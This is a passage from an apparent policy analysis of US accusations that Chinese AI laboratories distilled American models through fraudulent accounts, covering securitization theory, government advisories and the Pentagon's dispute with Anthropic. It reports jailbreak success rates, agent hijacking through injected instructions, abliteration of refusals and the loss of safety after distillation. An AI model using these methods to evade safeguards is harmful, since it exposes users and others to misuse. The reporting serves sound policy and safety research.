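Google's discussion of distillation names no Chinese company, but people in Washington soon cited it to support the claim that Google had accused Chinese companies. In April Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited the Google report when he told the House committee that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of "distillation attacks". Lawfare, a national security publication, also wrote that Google had accused Chinese companies in February.

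### Anthropic's figures

The first detailed numbers came on 23 February in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic said that the three Chinese companies had made their 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described what each was after:

- DeepSeek had Claude write out its reasoning, grade answers, and draft censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.
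- Moonshot sought coding, computer vision and the use of software tools, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases reports from other companies. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

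It is unclear how many of the exchanges were used to train a model. Resellers ran many of the accounts, and one network mixed copying with other customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI later wrote that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Anthropic replies that distillation has a recognisable pattern, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

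The post closely follows the plot that the Copenhagen School says helps a securitizing move succeed. The mortal danger is that models stripped of safeguards could help people make biological weapons, or end up in the military and surveillance systems of authoritarian governments. The point of no return is near, because "the window to act is narrow". The way out is "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers, and Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for export controls. The post hardly mentions Anthropic's own lost revenue. Anthropic wanted to protect the American lead in AI and people anywhere whom a model without safeguards might harm.

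Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China "for national security reasons", and it had this rule before it complained publicly about copying. A Chinese laboratory that opened a false account therefore broke a security rule as well as a contract, although a private company had written both.

Anthropic made its next disclosure in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees export controls. The Standard reported that Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why Anthropic looks for coordination between accounts.

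Anthropic's warning was now more specific. Lawfare quotes the company as saying that such distillation campaigns would help Chinese companies reach "Mythos Preview-level" cyber capabilities. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company also sent the warning to White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

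In *Fortune*, Osmonbekov (2026) treated the Alibaba dispute as a question for investors before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, because a lead is worth less if rivals can copy it cheaply. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to want the government's help, whether or not its warning is correct.

### The government takes over the claim

By then the White House had adopted the complaint. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of executive departments and agencies. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes him calling the campaigns "acts of malicious exploitation" and a threat to American innovation. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum named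 no company.

Kratsios also framed the threat in terms of the administration's concerns. ASIS International quotes his warning that distillation lets foreign actors remove the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those words echo a July 2025 order in which Trump told federal agencies to avoid what he called "woke AI". Balzacq's point that speakers tailor their words to their audience also applies within governments.

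Kratsios promised milder action by comparison. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists commitments to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. He set no deadline. Just Security reports that a day later, the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

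On 22 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios himself accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He offered no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

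The NSA, CISA and the FBI followed with their joint advisory on 8 September. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February post, and said that the campaigns threatened "U.S. technological leadership". They recommended that American AI companies take three "immediate actions": detect suspicious use, subtly alter answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful for training, and share what they find.

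A country can come second in a technology and remain safe, so presenting technological leadership as a matter of survival requires linking it to something whose loss would be grave. In the American statement that Chen and Li quote, that link is the claim that distillation enhances Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities. They also quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said of the AI race that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Bessent was describing the race as a matter of survival, but he was talking about the race as a whole rather than distillation in particular.

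The referent object, meaning the thing said to be under threat, shifted from a company's product to the nation's lead, though not steadily. OpenAI spoke of national rivalry in early 2025, while Google was still treating extraction as a business problem a year later. The change in who made the accusation was clearer. Companies with products to protect had accused their competitors, and by September three security agencies were making the accusation in their own names.

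### Dates that do not fit

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Several of these models came out after the first versions of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the same names. The table compares the two release timelines.

| Period | DeepSeek releases | American models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
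| 2023 and 2024 | V3 (December 2024) | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February to April 2025 | V3-0324 (March) | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July and August 2025 | V3.1 (August) | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI has released no models with those names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini by the first, and GPT-4.1 nano by the second.

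If "V3" means the whole family, every model in the table could have contributed to it, because all of them were released before V3.2. The agencies seem to have used "M2" the same way. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, which came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, but MiniMax released M2.1 afterward, in December 2025.

The stated period is still wrong under this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, too late to count as mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August. The reading also does not work for R1, whose last version came out in May 2025, six days after Claude Sonnet 4.

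Another oddity is that the list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Moonshot could learn from it without a false account. The agencies may have listed every American model that a company used, including those it used with permission.

The most likely explanation is careless drafting, perhaps an end date that someone forgot to extend. The errors do not show that the agencies invented the campaigns. But outsiders cannot check most of the advisory, and errors in the part they can check are a reason for caution about the rest. Just Security observed in the spring that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies. The advisory only partly fixes this, because readers cannot tell how much the agencies confirmed themselves and how much they took from the companies.

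Better independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers reported using GPT-4 in a similar way. These records show that training on US models' outputs is common and openly discussed in China, but they do not show networks of false accounts.

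The review also found that official Chinese documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to distil American models. This fits the government knowing about the campaigns better than it fits the government directing them. The agencies claimed only that the government "likely" knew.

### Is "attack" the right word?

Google, Anthropic and the House Foreign Affairs Committee have all used the word "attack". In Interconnects, Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because he thinks it leads people to blame the training method for what someone did to get the data. Anthropic's post says that distillation is legitimate but that some people use it illicitly. Lambert thinks the post does not make clear that the illicit use often involves something else, such as jailbreaking or a false identity.

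He thinks the choice of word matters because people with little technical knowledge will write the rules. If they associate distillation with crime, they may restrict a technique that academics and small American companies rely on. He compares this to how "open source" and "open weight" merged into "open models" in public debate, so few people now know the difference.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the word "attack". In computer security, an attack is any deliberate attempt to get from a system what its owner is trying to protect, and the term does not imply war or the involvement of a foreign state. Researchers have written about "model extraction attacks" since at least 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied simple commercial models by querying their APIs. Edwards (2026), in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, notes that the agencies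 matched the Chinese companies' methods to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems. A shared vocabulary helps engineers at different companies recognise the same behaviour. "Abuse", which Lambert prefers, may be too weak for an operation that replaces each banned account with a new one.

Google makes a point against this in its own report, where it says that extraction typically doesn't threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. Those are the three properties security engineers usually consider when judging an attack. A developer could answer that its model's hidden reasoning is confidential, but that wouldn't apply to a customer who pays for ordinary replies and trains a competing model on them. That customer breaks the supplier's terms without bypassing any protection.

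The term is therefore accurate for extracting hidden reasoning or evading a ban, but misleading for the training that follows. It also takes on a different meaning outside engineering. The bill before the House committee states that "model extraction attacks" threaten national security, and legislators who read it will probably not have a security engineer's definition in mind.

### How the accused answered

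DeepSeek gave its fullest answer before the 2026 accusations. In September 2025 *Nature* published its paper on R1, and the company's researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model, V3, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not added such text deliberately. This is plausible, because ChatGPT's writing was widespread on the web by 2024. Their denial addresses the January 2025 charge and does not cover later versions.

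Moonshot rejected the claims about K3. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off, Moonshot responds to the controversy"), quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business. He attributed K3's gains to original changes to the model's architecture and training, including a method that he said halved the cost of reaching a given performance. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, acknowledged that distillation could not account for its performance.

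*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a different argument from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", because Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. The joke is a fair reply to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. However, eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, so some customers must have had the model before then, about a month or more before K3 launched. Moonshot could not have pretrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in that time, but it could have added some of Fable's answers during fine-tuning.

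Beijing answered the advisory in general terms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). The commerce ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), accused Washington of politicising "a normal technical and commercial issue" to preserve an American monopoly in computing power and data. It offered talks and threatened countermeasures. Liu Wei, an AI researcher in Beijing whom Chen and Li interviewed, came close to an argument a securitization theorist might make when he said that Washington habitually confuses commercial competition with national security to justify sanctions.

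China's strongest argument is that US officials accused named companies of serious misconduct without publishing logs, account records or test results. Its case is weakest on the false accounts. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, pointed out that the foreign ministry had disputed neither the specific allegations against each company nor the description of how they routed their requests. Distillation is a common technique, but that does not explain why a company would need to disguise itself.

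The two governments were closer in private, and in at least one conversation they again treated the dispute as partly about property. AsiaOne reports that American commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended the technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment.

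### Who accepted the claim?

The executive branch accepted the security claim most fully. Within seven months of Anthropic's post, the White House, the State Department and three security agencies had repeated the core of the claim. The government changed its behaviour and gave the claim as its reason, which meets Floyd's test for a successful securitization. The case would probably pass Léonard's test too, since a joint advisory from these agencies about breaches of AI companies' terms of use was a new kind of policy. It fails Salter's test because no official gained new powers.

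Congress is a partial case. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283, a bill that would authorise sanctions over model extraction. In Roe's terms, the committee's members agreed that there was a security problem and recommended an extraordinary measure, but they could not enact it themselves.

It is less clear whether allied governments were convinced. American diplomats gave them the warning, but only American agencies signed the September advisory. A year earlier, the same three agencies had issued an advisory on Chinese state hackers jointly with agencies from a dozen other countries. The allies may not have been convinced about distillation, or Washington may not have asked them to sign.

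Many AI researchers rejected the claim, at least as Kratsios put it. Shen quotes experts who called the charge against Moonshot "political" and "reckless", partly on copyright grounds. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models. The startups were objecting to a possible remedy, which does not mean they doubted that the copying took place.

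Very little of this amounted to extraordinary measures. The government had issued a memorandum, a diplomatic cable and an advisory, and had made public accusations, but none of these penalised a Chinese company. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. A binding rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, but it applies whether or not a company distils.

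The American AI companies acted sooner. Zhou describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops customers from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with Z.AI's plans told Reuters in November that the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because safeguards of this kind were increasingly effective. This is one anonymous account of one delay. If it is right, a fairly ordinary commercial defence had some effect before any sanction did, which matters for Floyd's requirement that securitization should work better than less harmful alternatives.

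The companies may still need some help from the government. Just Security notes that they have been slow to exchange information about suspicious accounts because they fear breaking antitrust law. It suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tell them what they may share, as the two agencies did for cybersecurity in an ordinary 2014 policy statement.

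## Is the danger claimed for distilled models real?

A company's lost sales would not justify imposing sanctions or declaring a national emergency. People who want the government to act against distillation therefore argue that distilled models lack safeguards, that copied abilities reach China's military and police, and that copying destroys the profits that pay for American research. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

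### Are Chinese models easier to misuse?

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also add filters that check each question and answer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained refusals but not the filters. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past these defences.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI made plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also exposed AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, to instructions meant to hijack them. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey as agents running on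 the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

Part of the gap between DeepSeek's models and the American ones may come from how CAISI tested them. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using their makers' services. It can have done this only with the open-weight models, because the weights of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are not public. Filters in the makers' services may therefore have protected some of the American models, while DeepSeek's had only their training.

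CAISI also works for a government with a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But testers outside government have found similar weaknesses. *Security Stress Test*, by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) for the research group FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that simple attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time.

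Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. However, it never refused any of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

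Chinese open-weight models tend to be easier to misuse than closed American ones. Officials who say so are describing a real problem, but these tests cannot show what caused it.

### Does distillation weaken safeguards?

A student model can only learn from what its teacher's answers contain. A laboratory that wants its model to program well asks Claude programming questions, so it collects few examples of Claude refusing anything. Its model will have little caution unless the laboratory teaches it in some other way. Training on new material can also weaken refusals the model had already learned.

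Small experiments support this claim. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model. They then gave the same 50 harmful medical prompts to the student, the teacher and the original Llama. The student gave unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the original Llama. However, Meditron's own high failure rate made it a poor example to learn from.

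*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar loss when students learn only harmless tasks, in experiments that trained a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. Distillation meant to prevent jailbreaks can also make students less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, even though only 3.1 percent of jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini itself.

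The results in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) are more mixed. Models distilled from a reasoning teacher produced stereotypes in response to 10.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models were better at protecting private information, leaking it 5 percent of the time in one test, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary models. But they refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models refused about 0.5 percent.

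The safety claim is plausible for a developer who copies answers and does no further training. A frontier laboratory does much more training after copying, and can include safety training. The American security agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation along with DeepSeek and Moonshot, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks that DeepSeek's models did not. The comparison is rough, because the companies probably copied different amounts and CAISI tested their models at different times, but it suggests that a developer's own safety work matters a lot.

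Distillation may even fail to transfer some dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly in the joint British and American hacking tests. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for an average of 20.

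The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests, so a company copying Claude would collect few answers of that kind. The testers had turned these filters off for the American models, and so measured abilities that a copier could hardly reach. If this explanation is right, Claude's safeguards protected the public from the copy as well as from the original. Alternatively, K3 may be weak because Moonshot had not yet trained it much on such tasks.

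### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model provides some evidence on this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, released in October 2026, as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. According to the company's account, as reported by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, its engineers noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during training, although they had not set out to build a model that could hack. They said they traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because they planned to publish the weights, they removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

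They then measured the effect with a test that gives the model a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and allows three attempts to take control of the program. The flaws are recent and come from widely used software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 scored 33.3 percent and DeepSeek's rival V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent.

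The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they cancelled only about a sixth of what the extra training had added since K3. Moonshot could have removed more but chose not to. Doing so might have somewhat reduced the model's programming ability.

These scores come from Moonshot's own test, which seems easier than the governments' test. K3 took control of the target in a third of Moonshot's tasks and in none of the 41 Chrome tasks. An 81 percent score therefore doesn't measure the chance that K3.1 Pro could break into a given real system. The comparison between versions is more useful, because both took the same test.

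A model built on the same base went from 33 to 90.5 percent through training that Moonshot ran itself, which counts against the idea that copying is the main source of danger. Moonshot has not published the training material, so some of it may still have come from Claude or GPT. Hacking skill also grew partly out of broad programming data, so a company could copy harmless programming answers and end up with a model that is better at hacking.

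Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it does not extend what attackers can do, and that defenders need strong open models to check old code. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because Moonshot cannot cut off someone who misuses a downloaded copy, as the owner of a closed model could. The model's safeguards are also weak. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4 percent under attack.

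A determined user doesn't need a jailbreak either, because anyone who has the weights can edit them to remove refusals, a process called abliteration. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports that models altered this way have almost no guardrails. The same method works on American open-weight models. Removing dangerous knowledge before release is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, so Moonshot's approach is worth copying even though it reduced that knowledge only modestly.

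### Do copied abilities reach the Chinese military?

The Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, that found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on them. CNAS reports that Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. American officials go further and say that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations, though Just Security does not report what evidence they have.

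Other parts of the argument are inference. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China tries to make civilian technology available to its armed forces. Just Security cites a study in which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 military contracts and found that the policy creates regular routes from commercial laboratories into the military. The military could therefore probably obtain a model from Moonshot or MiniMax if it wanted one, but this does not show that either company has supplied one.

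CNAS also points out that some resellers of American models send their customers' prompts over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must help China's security services on request. This could expose the prompts, but the customers are largely Chinese, so the risk to Americans is less obvious.

Even a military contract doesn't show that the army gained anything from distillation. The contracts that Just Security cites concern DeepSeek, which had the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three companies Anthropic named in February. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies, as OpenAI and the security agencies allege.

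The Chinese military can also get models from other sources. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built an intelligence tool on Meta's open-weight model Llama. Even if every Chinese company stopped distilling, the army could still use Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and all the Chinese models already released. Writing propaganda for Taiwanese readers, for example, probably does not require the best model available.

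Distillation would matter more for tasks where a few months' progress makes a large difference, and hacking is probably one. CNAS warns that Chinese models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5 would make intrusions faster and harder to detect. It names Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that placed itself inside American critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which breached major telephone companies. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models now match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

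Since distillation saves computing power, it may have helped to narrow that gap. Anthropic's filters and Moonshot's own training are reasons to doubt that distillation accounts for most of the narrowing. Officials can show that the Chinese military uses Chinese AI, but they have not yet shown publicly how much worse that AI would be without training on American models' answers.

### Does copying destroy the reward for building frontier models?

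Just Security argues that copying harms American laboratories economically. The laboratories spend billions of dollars on training and recover the money from subscriptions and API fees. Customers pay because they cannot get the same abilities elsewhere. If a Chinese company copies those abilities and gives away the weights, customers have less reason to pay, and investors have less reason to fund the next model. Just Security also argues that copying undercuts American controls on chips.

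CNAS is more concerned with speed. It argues that copying frees Chinese companies' scarce computing power for other work, and that one company's gains spread because other Chinese developers can learn from its open models. It worries particularly about the point when AI begins to speed up AI research. A rival close behind at that point might accelerate too, and MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

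CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent after January 2025, which fits the claim that distillation takes customers from American companies. But many of the people who download a free model would never have paid for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given up the Chinese market themselves, so the damage would have to come from customers elsewhere who left because a Chinese model had become good enough, and who would have stayed if it had not been trained on the answers of American models.

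The government's own evidence is mixed. In its 2025 comparison, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance, and Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". In a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the American lead at roughly eight months. That lead gives American companies enough time to sell a better product, but perhaps not enough to recover the cost of a very expensive one.

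Toner told the Senate that several other factors are "at least as important" as distillation in helping Chinese companies keep up. Some are legitimate, including the skill of Chinese engineers. Others are more conventional thefts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it builds its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking secrets, including designs for Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories.

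CNAS could accept all of this and still want to stop distillation, because a problem can be worth solving even if it isn't the largest one. Toner answers that effort is limited. A company that assigns investigators to distillation has fewer left to look for Chinese hackers who use its models in attacks, and strict limits on customers who seem suspicious will also restrict honest ones. She prefers measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about misuse.

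Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the Interconnected newsletter, raises a different objection. According to Lambert in Interconnects, Xu thinks Chinese companies that rely on distillation will stay close behind the frontier but never learn what they need to pass it. Cutting off distillation would widen American companies' lead for a while, then leave them with stronger competitors. Lambert compares this to the debate over advanced chips.

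Xu and CNAS disagree mainly about timing. If AI is about to speed up its own development, a lead of even a year or two could be decisive, and the long-run effect on Chinese companies hardly matters. If progress depends on many years of work by people and institutions, Xu's warning matters more. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot is already learning to train models well by itself, so distillation may do less harm to both the United States and Chinese companies than the two sides suppose.

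Lost profits alone are not a security matter by the Copenhagen School's standard. The economic argument therefore depends on a further claim, usually that the country with the best AI will have the stronger military, so the gaps in the evidence about military use weaken it too.

### What would each argument justify?

Weak safeguards are a reason to regulate models regardless of what they were trained on. An open-weight model that can break into hospital computer systems is equally dangerous whether or not it was distilled from another model. Governments could require tests before release, and developers could remove dangerous material as Moonshot did, but more thoroughly. American suppliers can close false accounts under their contracts. An emergency order against distillation would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

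Evidence of military use supports trade measures against the companies involved. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and didn't need to show that the company had distilled anything. Just Security notes that the legal standard is fairly low, requiring "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". A contract with an army unit is a specific fact about one company, but China's policy of military-civil fusion applies to every Chinese company, so it gives no reason to restrict one rather than another.

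The economic argument most clearly supports contract enforcement, with penalties for fraud where a company can prove it. The CNAS and Just Security proposals go much further, calling for the president to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to block foreigners' property and transactions. CNAS would start with sanctions on resellers and a ban on supplying AI services to the Chinese developers, then block the developers entirely if they continued. Just Security would begin with Entity List restrictions and tell the companies what they must do to have them lifted, which would satisfy part of Floyd's requirement that emergency measures end when the threat does.

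Nobody has yet made a strong enough public case for declaring this kind of emergency. That case would have to show that copying is a large cause of China's progress, that losing the American lead would endanger the country, and that milder remedies are failing. CNAS concedes that nobody can precisely measure how much China gains, but argues that "policymakers cannot wait for complete information to act". That is a good reason to close accounts and share warnings now, because companies can reverse those steps if they prove mistaken. It is a weaker reason to impose blocking sanctions, since Just Security itself warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American industry needs.

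## What happens when access to a company's model becomes a security question?

Anthropic asked the US government to treat the copying of its models as a national security matter, and in 2025 it turned away Chinese-owned customers on security grounds. In 2026 officials invoked national security against Anthropic, first to exclude Claude from military systems and then to stop foreigners from using its newest models. These disputes were about who may use a model and on what terms, which suppliers and customers normally settle by contract.

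### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary elsewhere. The Decoder mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, a trend the *Financial Times* linked to efforts to acquire American technology.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extends its sales ban to organisations anywhere in the world that are controlled through ownership from a country where Anthropic does not sell. This includes any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Majority ownership is only one example of control, so Anthropic could also refuse a firm with a smaller but decisive Chinese stake.

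Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that their staff would find this hard to resist regardless of their own preferences. Such customers might use Claude for military work, or to improve their own models through distillation. Anthropic added that they could then compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries, so its stated security reasons include a commercial one. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at risk from the ban in the hundreds of millions. Risking that much is some evidence of sincerity, although Anthropic also gains when rivals cannot learn from Claude.

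OpenAI had begun blocking API requests from China in July 2024, before Anthropic's rule, though Microsoft continued to sell some Chinese businesses access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, while Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) mistakenly called Anthropic's rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales there. Anthropic's rule was new in its ownership test, which also covers Chinese companies operating abroad.

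The referent object, meaning the thing presented as under threat, was the security of the United States and its allies. Anthropic needed nobody's agreement to refuse customers, because a supplier may generally choose whom it sells to, and it did not bypass any legal procedure. The same statement called for strong export controls, so it did have an audience in Washington. Rejected customers had no hearing or appeal, but they could buy from another supplier.

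### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and kill people without human control.

For two years the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had no problem with these limits. According to the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

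That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with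 Anthropic.

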